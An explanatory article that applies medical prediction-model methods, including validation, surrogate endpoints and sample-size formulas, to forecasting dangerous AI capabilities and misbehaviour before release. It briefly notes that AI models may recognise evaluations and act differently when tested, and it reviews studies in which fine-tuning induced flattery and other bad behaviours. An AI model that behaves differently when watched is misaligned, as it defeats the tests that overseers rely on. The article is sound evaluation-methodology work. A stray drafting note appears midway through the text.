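# Validated prediction of dangerous AI capabilities and behaviour from measurements made before release

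## What a validated prediction model is

A prediction model is a fixed rule that turns measurements available now into a probability, or a rate, for some later outcome. Doctors use such rules to estimate a patient's chance of having a stroke, or of surviving an operation. AI safety researchers would like something similar for AI models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents: a rule that takes test results and training records from before release and forecasts what the AI model will later be able to do, or will in fact do. Medicine is the obvious place to look for method, because its statisticians have built prediction models for decades and have published a good deal about how they fail. (A prediction model is a predictor for short, although medical authors usually keep that word for a single input such as age.)

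### A ten-year forecast of heart disease

British guidelines recommend a calculator called QRISK3 for judging who is at risk of heart disease and stroke. A doctor enters the patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol ratio, smoking habits and many other facts, including whether the patient gets migraines, and the calculator gives the probability of cardiovascular disease within the next ten years. The national guideline sets the threshold for high risk at 10%.

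A predicted risk is meaningful only if the outcome, the population and the unit of prediction are defined first. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) defined the outcome as a first diagnosis of coronary heart disease, ischaemic stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") recorded in general practice, hospital or death records. It included only people aged 25 to 84 who did not already have cardiovascular disease and were not taking statins, which lower cholesterol. The unit of prediction, meaning what counts as one case, was a patient, and an event was a patient who later received one of those diagnoses. A 12% risk under these definitions is different from a 12% risk of, say, dying of a heart attack within five years.

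### From development to use

In the first stage, development, Hippisley-Cox and her co-authors used the records of 7.89 million patients at 981 English general practices, among whom 363,565 events occurred, to estimate how much weight to give each input. The danger is overfitting. The weights can reflect chance patterns in the development data, and the predictor then performs better on those patients than it will on new ones. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. They drew samples of various sizes from a trial of 20,207 injured patients and fitted a predictor of death to each, using four real clinical measurements and ten columns of random noise. When they scored each predictor on the patients used to fit it, small samples gave anything from 0.7 to just under 1 on a ranking scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.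 The full data gave 0.815.

Internal validation guards against this by testing the predictor on other cases from the population that supplied the development data. Researchers often use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, ten groups, rebuild the predictor on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every group. They measure discrimination, which is how well the predictor ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it, and calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that a predictor can be good at one and poor at the other.

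The QRISK3 researchers held back 328 practices, with 2.67 million patients, and found good discrimination and calibration when they tested the model on them. This test was weaker than its size suggests, because the practices were a random quarter of the same English database. Collins and colleagues advise against random splits in general, because splitting a small dataset leaves too few cases for both development and testing, while a model developed on a very large one overfits so little that testing it on the held-back data adds almost no new information.

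External validation is a stricter test, in which researchers apply the predictor unchanged to another place, time or population. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2024) tested QRISK3 this way when comparing it with its successor, QR4. Among women, QRISK3's discrimination score was modestly lower in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland (0.831) than in a later English sample (0.862). Calibration worsened much more. The calibration slope, which should be 1 and rises above 1 when predicted risks are too close together, went from 1.00 to 1.68, and in Wales it passed 2. Some of this may come from how outcomes were measured, since outside England the researchers had general practice records but no linked hospital or death records. Still, anyone who had read only the English results would have expected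 the predicted percentages to be more accurate elsewhere than they were.

Results like these have made statisticians wary of the word "validated". In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that validation is never finished because patient populations differ, people measure inputs and outcomes differently, and both populations and measurements change over time. One good external result shows only how a model performed in one setting at one time, and even a model with a long record of good results can predict poorly at the next hospital. Researchers still test models, but "validated" is best read as shorthand for a record of where and when a model was tested and how well it performed.

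Predictors need updating because their performance drifts. QRISK appeared in 2007 and QRISK2 in 2008. Its developers then recalibrated QRISK2 every year to the latest data, as smoking rates and the incidence of heart disease fell and record-keeping improved. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* (Steyerberg, Moons and colleagues, 2013) recommends recalibrating an existing predictor or adding a new input to it over building a new one.

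The last stage is to test whether using the predictor helps people. An accurate forecast helps patients only if somebody acts differently because of it, and the clearest way to check is a randomised trial. Steyerberg and colleagues describe one, STarTBack, in which some patients with back pain received care matched to their predicted risk of disability and others received the best available care without matching. The first group had a larger reduction in disability, at lower cost. But two predictors for severe head injury, each built on data from more than 8,000 patients, did well in validation and were still too uncertain to guide decisions about limiting treatment.

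Using a prediction model also makes it harder to keep checking its accuracy. If a doctor treats a patient whom the model rates at high risk of a heart attack, and the treatment prevents it, the forecast looks wrong. Van Calster and Steyerberg's group note that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. The same would be true if a developer retrained an AI model because of an alarming forecast.

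Most predictors never reach these later stages. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimate that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles developing clinical prediction models by 2024. Of the 109 such articles they read closely, 80% reported discrimination, 28% reported calibration and 13% reported an external validation. Only a third published the final predictor, which others need in order to test it. External validation may have become a little more common. A keyword count in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* found an attempt at it in 604 of 4,354 abstracts from 2025, or 13.9%, against 1.3% in 2007. But keyword counts overstate the rate, since about a fifth of 90 papers from 2021 that seemed to contain an external validation only discussed it as future work.

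### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask for

Medical statisticians have responded with two tools, one for people who write up prediction studies and one for people who judge them. The first is *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting checklist of 27 items. Researchers who follow it must define the outcome and its time horizon, and say how and when they assessed it. They must justify the sample size, report the number of events, explain how they handled missing data, and give performance with confidence intervals. They must also say how the evaluation data differ from the development data, provide the full predictor so that others can run it (or state what restricts access), and say whether they registered the study and wrote a protocol beforehand. These items cover only disclosure, so a bad study can satisfy all of them, and Collins, Moons and their co-authors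 state that the checklist is not a tool for appraising quality.

Reviewers can assess a predictor with PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which covers four domains: participants and data sources, inputs, outcome, and analysis. They answer 16 questions about how well the researchers developed the predictor and 18 about the risk of bias in its evaluation. Bias here means a systematic overestimate or underestimate of the predictor's performance. Reviewers separately judge applicability, meaning whether the people, inputs and outcome in the study match the intended use. For example, a flawless study of hospital patients may be of little use to a family doctor.

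The "AI" in both names refers to machine-learning methods for building the predictor. The tools are for forecasts about patients, and nobody should expect them to fit forecasts about AI models exactly. Several of the PROBAST+AI questions carry over with hardly a change of wording, though:

- *Were the inputs available when the predictor was meant to be used?* A forecast that needs the finished AI model's test scores is no help to a developer deciding whether to continue a training run.
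- *Did the people who assessed the outcome do so without knowing the inputs?* A grader who has seen worrying results from before release may read later transcripts more harshly.
- *Did the researchers avoid data leakage, where information from development slips into the evaluation?* Two AI models that share most of their training are nearly the same patient, and putting one on each side of the split makes the test too easy.

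### Release decisions without a tested forecast

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model is in a similar position to the doctor. The developer has results from evaluations, which test what the AI model can do or tends to do, and must judge from them what will happen later, among users whose requests nobody has seen yet. Doctors can look up how QRISK3 performed on millions of people, but developers rarely have a comparable record for evaluation scores, where someone used the scores to forecast later behaviour and then checked the forecast.

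Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) complain in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that developers still include static benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) in their criteria for deployment, although these benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in use. They cite a count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations by the end of 2023 took account of how people interact with the system.

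Capabilities and propensities call for different forecasts. A capability is what an AI model can do when pushed, such as giving useful instructions for building a weapon. A propensity is how often it does something unprompted, such as rating job applicants lower because they are women. Testers who push too gently will underestimate a capability. This happened with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. After its release, people discovered that prompting it to reason step by step markedly improved its results on many tasks, with no change to the model itself. A measured propensity depends on the mix of situations in which the behaviour is counted, so an AI model that misbehaves once in a thousand test conversations might do so far more or far less often among real users. Most clinical predictors forecast what will happen to a patient in the ordinary course of life, which is closer to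 a propensity, so medicine's methods probably transfer more easily to forecasting propensities.

### Chan's prediction evaluations

The most direct proposal for testing forecasts about AI models comes from Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Chan proposes giving forecasters, perhaps the developer's own evaluation team, the results of one set of evaluations and having them predict the results of a second set without running it. If they cannot predict how the model will do on more tests, Chan reasons, they probably cannot predict what it will do in the world.

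He gives the example of a regulator who must approve a high-risk AI model before release. The developer submits the AI model with its evaluation results. The regulator then builds new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs, and puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they cannot run the tests. The staff read a detailed description of each test and predict, yes or no, whether the AI model will succeed. The regulator compares these predictions with what the AI model does. If the staff do little better than chance, the regulator might ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the staff can predict better.

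Chance is an unreliable standard for judging these predictions. Chan puts it at about 50% for yes-or-no questions, but if the AI model fails nine tests in ten, a developer who always answers "no" will score 90% without understanding the model. Chan's other suggestion works better, which is to compare the developer with a control group who know only basic facts such as the AI model's size and the computing power used to train it. He also notes that underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it, but if a regulator penalises only underestimates, developers will learn to exaggerate. To prevent this, he suggests grading the reasoning along with the answer, or penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate.

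Chan raises doubts about whether this is worth doing. A developer who doubts that its evaluations will generalise could run more of them, and if those also look safe, it may not matter that some results were surprising. It might also turn out that everyone is about equally bad at predicting evaluation results, which would be worth learning once but would leave little reason to test each developer separately. He also leaves open how feasible such prediction is without running the AI model.

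The first of these doubts seems to me_placeholder

[Drafting slip: please delete the unfinished line directly above. The section continues here.]

A team's past success at predicting unfamiliar results is at least some evidence about the cases it has not tested. The objection that a developer could just run more evaluations is serious, but users will always find situations that no test covered. GPT-4 went through extensive evaluation, and people still found ways around its safeguards shortly after release. However, a record of successful forecasts is evidence about the particular team that made them. QRISK3 is a fixed rule that any doctor can apply, whereas a good score in Chan's exercise may depend on the judgement of a few people who later change jobs.

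### Borrowing from drugs, cars and aircraft

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from industries that learned to test their products, often after a crisis: measurements must track real-world performance, testers must keep refining them, and the institutions that do this work need funding. Their precedents come from drug regulation, car safety and aviation more than from prognostic research, but the logic is close to external validation. Drug makers test before approval, and doctors and patients continue to report harms afterwards. Such reports helped to reveal heart inflammation after covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

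For AI, Weidinger and colleagues want developers to compare results from before release with monitoring after it, and to use the comparison to correct the tests. For example, if an AI model's code passes every functional test but monitoring shows that users often misunderstand and misapply it, developers should add a test of whether people can read the code. Weidinger and colleagues admit that AI is harder to test than a car, because its uses are open-ended, the same input can produce different outputs, and some harms may emerge only over long relationships with users. Testing is also expensive. One run of HELM, a shared set of benchmarks, on 30 AI models in 2022 cost $38,000 in access fees and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

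Neither proposal amounts to a validated predictor. Chan's forecasters record their predictions in advance, but they predict only the results of further tests. Weidinger and colleagues want evidence from actual use, but their feedback loop does not require anyone to write down a probability first. A prognostic study needs both a stated risk for each patient and a record of what then happened to that patient.

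## Choosing the outcome and the unit of prediction

A predictor can be no better than the record of outcomes researchers use to build and test it. Suppose hospital clerks failed to record half of all strokes. A predictor built on their records would estimate patients' risk of stroke at about half its true value, yet it would look well calibrated when tested against the same records.

Researchers have no agreed standard for calling an AI model dangerous, as most doctors do for diagnosing heart disease, so they have to choose which outcome to forecast. The main candidates, from furthest from harm to closest, are a later benchmark score, a statistically detectable rise in a bad behaviour, the rate of misbehaviour in real use, and real-world harm itself. Outcomes closer to harm are generally rarer and take longer to observe.

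### Four outcomes, from test scores to harm

A later benchmark score is the easiest outcome to get. An answer key or automated grader labels the replies, every AI model gets a score, and the only wait is for the test to run. But the score depends heavily on the grader. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five safety benchmarks that all draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, and had each benchmark's grader mark the same replies to all five sets of prompts. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own grader rated 97% of replies unsafe, while the JailbreakBench grader, which looks for specific harmful details, rated about 12% of the same replies unsafe.

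The ranking of the 13 AI models that Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested also shifted. The safest and the least safe mostly kept their places, but one model adapted for finance ranged over nine positions depending on the prompts and the grader. A forecast could therefore be very accurate for one of these scores and badly wrong for the others.

One yes-or-no outcome is whether a bad behaviour becomes detectably more common after a change to an AI model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this outcome in *Alignment Forecasting* to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. For each of 16 bad behaviours, such as flattering the user, they prepared 200 multiple-choice questions with exactly one bad answer and counted how often the model picked it. A rise qualified as an event only if it was statistically significant and exceeded the drift that the same model showed after fine-tuning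 on harmless data. They needed the second requirement because, with 200 questions, even a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant.

About 22% of the cases in their test set were events, and the outcome is known as soon as the fine-tuning and the questions are done. Both make the outcome easier to analyse statistically. However, the label ignores severity, so an AI model that goes from 2% bad answers to 6% can count the same as one that goes from 2% to 60%. Picking a bad answer from a list is also different from behaving badly in conversation. When Chen and colleagues removed suspect examples from a real training dataset, the fine-tuned models usually did better on the questions. They also tested one model in open-ended conversations run by an automated auditor, where the advantage was too small to distinguish from noise.

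The rate of misbehaviour in real use is much closer to what a developer wants to know. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, using automated graders. For GPT-5.4, it counted cases between 7 and 21 days after release. Across the releases studied, rates ranged from about 0.1 per 100,000 replies for extremist content to about 268 for fabricated facts. At the lowest rate, a researcher would need to check about ten million replies to find ten cases.

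Even for this outcome, a forecast has to specify its time window and population. The time window matters because the rate in the typical category varied more within the life of one release than between one release and the next. The population matters because Williams and colleagues left out business customers, software that calls the AI model directly, and conversations with attached files, where the rates could be quite different.

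Real-world harm is the outcome everybody cares about, but nobody labels it systematically. A bad reply may hurt no one because the user ignores it. When someone does get hurt, a doctor, a bank or a court may see the damage without knowing that an AI model contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that a lack of incident reporting makes it difficult to judge how well developers' precautions work. The frequency of most harms is therefore unknown. Harm might also take days to appear if a model helps with a fraud, or years if it helps with a weapon. Everyone hopes the worst harms never happen, but researchers would then have no events to fit a predictor to.

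### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Medical researchers also replace slow outcomes with quick ones, called surrogate endpoints. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as an example that works. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have amply shown that doing so prevents heart attacks and strokes. The makers of a new blood-pressure drug therefore need to show only that it lowers blood pressure.

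Extra heartbeats after a heart attack looked like an equally good surrogate. Survivors who had many of them were more likely to die suddenly, and drugs could suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing them saved lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

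The extra beats were a real warning sign, but they failed as a surrogate because the drugs affected the risk of death in some way that the beats did not capture. A measurement can therefore forecast an outcome well while people only observe it, but stop forecasting well once people try to change the measured value. AI developers often do this. If a developer retrains an AI model until it passes a safety test, the earlier link between test scores and behaviour may no longer hold.

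CAST is an extreme case, but surrogates generally seem to make treatments look better than they are. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* estimates that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overstate the health benefit by more than 40%, although the lower end of the confidence interval is only about 5%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) takes the medical rule that a proxy supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest, and applies it to AI safety tests.

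A milder version of the CAST problem appears in the ChatGPT data. OpenAI tests each new AI model on prompts that made earlier ones misbehave. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of unsafe replies in the test's sexual-content category fell from 6.6% to 3.9%. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of such content in real use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. Users were not randomly assigned to the two versions, so a change in what they asked for may explain some of the rise. This is also one of the worse examples, but across 27 comparisons of this kind, the test predicted the direction of change correctly in only 16, which is a weak record for a surrogate.

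### Hazardous knowledge and a real laboratory

For biological weapons, the usual surrogate is a written test of hazardous knowledge. Leading AI models outperform experts on several of these tests. But the fear is about what an untrained person could do with an AI model's help, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

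The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. They got safety training but no technical instruction. The developers' safety classifiers were off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance.

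That outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%).

The secondary findings look somewhat better for the AI models. Success rates were higher with AI in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. The gap was wider and significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and across the later tasks a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

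The trial is weaker evidence than CAST, because only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. All these figures were too high, and the novices' low success rates left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. It therefore does not prove that AI gives novices no help.

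Still, nobody could have worked out these results from the test scores. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The participants and tasks differed, so comparing the two studies does not precisely measure how much of the benefit is lost in the laboratory. But a forecaster who had seen only the computer results would probably have expected a much larger benefit there.

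Knowledge scores are a limited guide even to what an AI model will write. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial AI models on chemical and biological hazards. It scored each model's knowledge, its resistance to persistent questioning, and how usable its answers were when that resistance failed. The correlations between these scores were weak to moderate (0.33 to 0.56). None of the scores measures actual harm, which also depends on what the user intends and where the model runs.

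### The evaluation gap

Bengio's group uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the world. They give three reasons for it. Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because an AI model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. And testers cannot think of everything that might go wrong. In one of their examples, AI models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

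The design of the benchmarks widens the gap. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% cover only risks defined in advance. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A typical benchmark can therefore count a rude joke and a workable recipe for poison as one failure each.

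Yu and colleagues suggest bringing the scores closer to real use by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are among users. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of test prompts about self-harm (97.8%) and hate (95.1%), but the formula gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. This improves on the raw score, but it assumes that a model refuses harmful requests from real users as often as it refuses the test prompts, and the ChatGPT figures on sexual content are a reason to doubt that.

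For propensities, the rate of misbehaviour in real use is probably the best outcome available now. It is close to harm and has a clear time window, and developers can measure it within weeks. It is harder to find an outcome for dangerous capabilities, because a developer cannot wait to see whether someone uses them. A trial like Hong's is the nearest substitute, but eight weeks in a laboratory is a long time to add to every release.

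### What counts as one case

To predict an AI's capabilities or behaviour, researchers have to decide what counts as one case, and their choice determines what they can forecast. This was simpler for the developers of QRISK3, the heart-disease calculator, who could count patients.

If each prompt is a case, a researcher can collect a million cases and estimate quite precisely how often one AI model will misbehave on similar prompts. But a developer usually wants to know about the next AI model. For that question each AI model is a case, and there are few of them. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from only four AI models, all in the same series from the same company. A sample like this provides a great deal of evidence about those four models but very little about unrelated ones.

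Chen and colleagues count each combination of AI model, training dataset and bad behaviour as a case, which turns 17 AI models, 32 datasets and 16 behaviours into more than 5,000 cases. These cases are closely related, because a dataset that corrupts one AI model will often corrupt others, and one that causes flattery may also cause deception. The test set has 426 cases but only five AI models, so it tests whether the forecasts work for new AI models much less thoroughly than 426 cases would suggest.

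The number of independent cases is smaller still because some AI models are related. Only four of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's 13 AI models were standard releases, and the other nine were modified versions of existing models. Bengio and colleagues write that even separately developed AI models may process information in similar ways and share weaknesses.

### Where an AI model is unlike a patient

It may be better to compare an AI model to a hospital and each conversation to a patient. A researcher with data on thousands of patients from four hospitals can predict outcomes at those four fairly well, but has only four examples of how hospitals differ. A hospital's death rate also depends on which patients it treats, much as an AI model's measured propensity depends on who uses it.

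Both comparisons have limits. AI models can increasingly tell an evaluation from real use and may act differently when tested, whereas a patient's awareness of a blood test does not usually change the result. An illness mostly affects the patient who has it, but a fault in one AI model can affect every product built on it at once, including products in medicine, finance and education. Developers also build new models deliberately, often to fix problems with the previous one, so these models are not random draws from a stable population.

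In other ways, prediction is much easier for AI researchers than for doctors. Researchers can ask an AI model the same question thousands of times and see how much its answers vary. CAST needed a placebo group because no patient could both take the drug and not take it, but researchers can copy a model, change one copy, and compare how the two reply to the same conversation. A developer who retrains a model because of an alarming forecast can also keep the old copy and check, at least in tests, whether it would have misbehaved.

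Retraining allows experiments that no ethics committee would permit on patients. Chen and colleagues deliberately trained AI models on data designed to corrupt them, and for some datasets they varied the share of bad examples (10%, 25% or 50%). They could produce as many events as they needed instead of waiting for them. However, their datasets typically had only 1,000 examples, and fine-tuning on so few is very different from the full training of a new AI model. Another limitation is that researchers can replay what people typed to the old AI model, but have to wait for release to find out what people will ask the new one.

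## How many models and events are needed

To build a predictor, researchers need enough cases in which the outcome occurred, whether they wait for those cases or create them by deliberately training AI models badly. Medical statisticians have formulas for how many cases are enough. For forecasts about whole AI models, these formulas usually give a number in the hundreds, while the main studies so far have used between four and 38.

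### Why events matter more than cases

An overfitted predictor gives probabilities that are too close to 1 for people at above-average risk and too close to 0 for people at below-average risk, as Riley, Ensor and colleagues explain in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (2020). Overfitting is most likely when there are many inputs and few events.

Statisticians often treat the smaller of two counts, events or non-events, as the effective sample size for a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a researcher has records on 1,000 AI models, three of which later helped someone carry out a cyberattack, and wants to know what set those three apart. The three could share many features by chance, such as the day of the week they were released. The other 997 show that the outcome is rare, but they add little information about what the three have in common. The same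 problem would arise if 997 models had helped with attacks and three had not.

For years the usual rule was to have at least ten events for each input. It became popular after simulation studies in the 1990s, but those mostly examined how well researchers could estimate the effect of each input, not how accurate the final risk predictions were. Riley and his co-authors admit that they used to rely on the rule. Some statisticians have recommended fewer than ten events per input, and others 15, 20 or even 50.

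*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples that show why no single number of events per input works for every model. A model that predicts Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, from 24 inputs needs 668 patients and about 116 events, or 4.8 events per input, because the inputs together separate infected from uninfected patients well. A model that predicts whether a blood clot will recur needs 4,286 patients and about 577 events, or 23 per input, because its 25 inputs explain much less and weak signals are harder to tell from noise.

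The count of inputs must include every one that the researchers tried, even those they later dropped. An AI developer that screens 40 benchmark scores and keeps the four that fit best might count only four inputs, but the risk of overfitting depends on all 40.

### Riley's three criteria

Riley and colleagues propose three criteria to replace the ten-event rule for yes-or-no outcomes. A study needs enough cases to meet all three.

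The first criterion limits overfitting, which statisticians measure with a shrinkage factor, S. This is the number by which they would multiply the effects of all the inputs to make the forecasts less extreme. An S of 1 means no correction. In one study of 394 patients with diabetes who were starting dialysis, 84 of whom died within a year, researchers estimated S at 0.903. They therefore cut every effect by about 10%, which reduced the weight on smoking from 0.631 to 0.570. Riley's group want S to be at least 0.9, which requires

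n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

where n is the number of cases, p is the number of inputs tried and ln is the natural logarithm. (Strictly, p counts parameters, so an input with three categories counts as two.) R² is the Cox-Snell value, a measure of how much better the predictor fits new cases than a forecast that gives everyone the average risk.

The formula starts from the approximation S = 1 − p/LR, where LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much the inputs improve the fit to the development data. Inputs of pure noise would raise LR by about p on average, so p/LR is roughly the share of the improvement that comes from chance. LR also equals −n ln(1 − R²), where R² is calculated in the development data. This R² is too optimistic, so Riley and colleagues replace it with the R² they expect in new cases divided by S, and solve for n.

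Cox-Snell values take some getting used to, because for yes-or-no outcomes they cannot reach 1. The maximum is 0.63 when the outcome occurs in 20% of cases and only 0.11 when it occurs in 1%. Nagelkerke's R² divides the Cox-Snell value by this maximum, so that it runs from 0 to 1. A tiny Cox-Snell value does not make a predictor useless. One predictor of blood clots after childbirth scored 0.001, because clots followed only 7.2 in 10,000 deliveries, and yet it had an AUROC of 0.70. (AUROC is the chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher score than a random case without it.)

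Under the second criterion, Nagelkerke's R² should be at most 0.05 higher in the development data than expected in new cases. This holds if S is at least R²/(R² + 0.05 × max R²), where max R² is the highest possible Cox-Snell value. If this minimum is above 0.9, it replaces 0.9 in the first formula.

The third criterion is that the study should estimate the overall risk to within 0.05, since a predictor that gets the average wrong will get most individual risks wrong too. The formula is

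n = (1.96/0.05)² φ(1 − φ)

where φ is the proportion of cases in which the outcome occurs, 0.05 is the margin of error and 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence interval.

Researchers have to guess R² before they collect any data. Riley and colleagues suggest taking it from earlier predictors of the same outcome, or assuming a Nagelkerke value of 0.15, which is typical in medicine. They allow 0.5 when an input measures the outcome directly at an earlier date, such as when current smoking is used to predict smoking next year. The rate at which an AI model misbehaves late in training might be a similar input for predicting its behaviour after release.

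### Four inputs and a 20% outcome

Suppose a developer wants to forecast whether an AI model will show some dangerous behaviour within six months of release. The predictor has four inputs, and the behaviour appears in 20% of AI models. The criteria then give these minimum numbers of AI models:

| Criterion | Modest inputs (Nagelkerke R² 0.15) | Strong inputs (Nagelkerke R² 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage factor of at least 0.9 | 360 | 93 |
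| Optimism in R² of at most 0.05 | 119 | 103 |
| Overall risk within 0.05 | 246 | 246 |
| Minimum to meet all three | 360 | 246 |
| Expected events at that minimum | 72 | 49 |

With modest inputs, the Cox-Snell value is 0.15 × 0.63, or about 0.095, and the first formula gives 360 AI models. Strong inputs greatly reduce the concern about overfitting, but the developer still needs 246 AI models to estimate how common the behaviour is. The old rule would have required 40 events and so 200 AI models, which is fewer than either column requires. If the developer had found the four modest inputs by screening 40 candidates, the first criterion alone would require about 3,600 AI models.

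The third criterion is too lenient for rare outcomes. If the behaviour appeared in 1% of AI models, the formula would require only 16 models, because it allows an error of five percentage points either way. Estimating a 1% risk to within half a percentage point would require about 1,500.

Studies of AI models have had far fewer cases. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested their forecasting methods on 38 AI models. Chen and colleagues had 17, and Williams and colleagues had four deployments. None of these studies tried to forecast a single yes-or-no outcome for each AI model, so judging them against the 360 would be unfair, but the comparison shows how far off such a forecast is. Among 38 AI models, a developer would expect about eight events, and the estimate of the overall risk would be uncertain by plus or minus 13 percentage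 points. For a forecast of modest strength, 38 AI models are too few to support even one input. Four deployments would probably contain one event or none. All these numbers apply only when each case is an AI model rather than a prompt.

### Good on average is not enough

*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even Riley's minimum is often too low. Riley's formulas give a sample large enough for predictors to perform well on average, if many teams each collected a sample of that size and built their own. The paper distinguishes this goal from assurance, which requires a sample large enough for most of those teams, say 80%, to end up with a good predictor. Assurance is presumably the more useful goal for a developer, who builds only one predictor.

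The difference is largest for predictors with few inputs. In *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) simulated an outcome that occurred in 10% of cases. They chose sample sizes that would give a calibration slope of 0.9 in the typical sample. (A slope below 1 means that forecasts are too extreme.) With four inputs, only 54% of predictors had an acceptable slope, defined as between 0.85 and 1.15. Raising this to 80% required 2.7 times as many cases. If the same multiple applied to the example above, it would need about 970 AI models instead of 360. With 18 or more inputs, the two calculations gave similar sample sizes.

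Pavlou, Omar and Ambler also point out that the shrinkage formula gives too small a number when the inputs are strong. Researchers may need to add 20% when the AUROC is 0.8 and to double the number when it is 0.9. In the example with strong inputs, doubling 93 gives 186, so the minimum would still be the 246 needed to estimate the overall risk.

A predictor can also do well across a population and still be unreliable for one member of it. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2022) warn that small datasets produce unstable predictions. If the researchers had recruited different patients, the predictor might have given the same person a very different risk. Riley and Collins define four levels of stability, from the average prediction in the population to the prediction for one individual. Reliable individual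 predictions can require far more data than the usual minimum. Researchers can check for instability by drawing many new samples from their own data, rebuilding the predictor on each, and seeing how much one person's predicted risk changes.

In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) note that standard performance measures miss the uncertainty in each person's prediction, and that predictions may be certain enough for some patients but not for others. They propose expressing this uncertainty as an effective sample size for each person.

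Individual stability probably matters more for AI than for medicine. A health service that uses an unstable predictor on a million patients may still do some good overall. But a developer is deciding whether to release a single AI model, which may well differ from most models in the development data.

### How many cases a test needs

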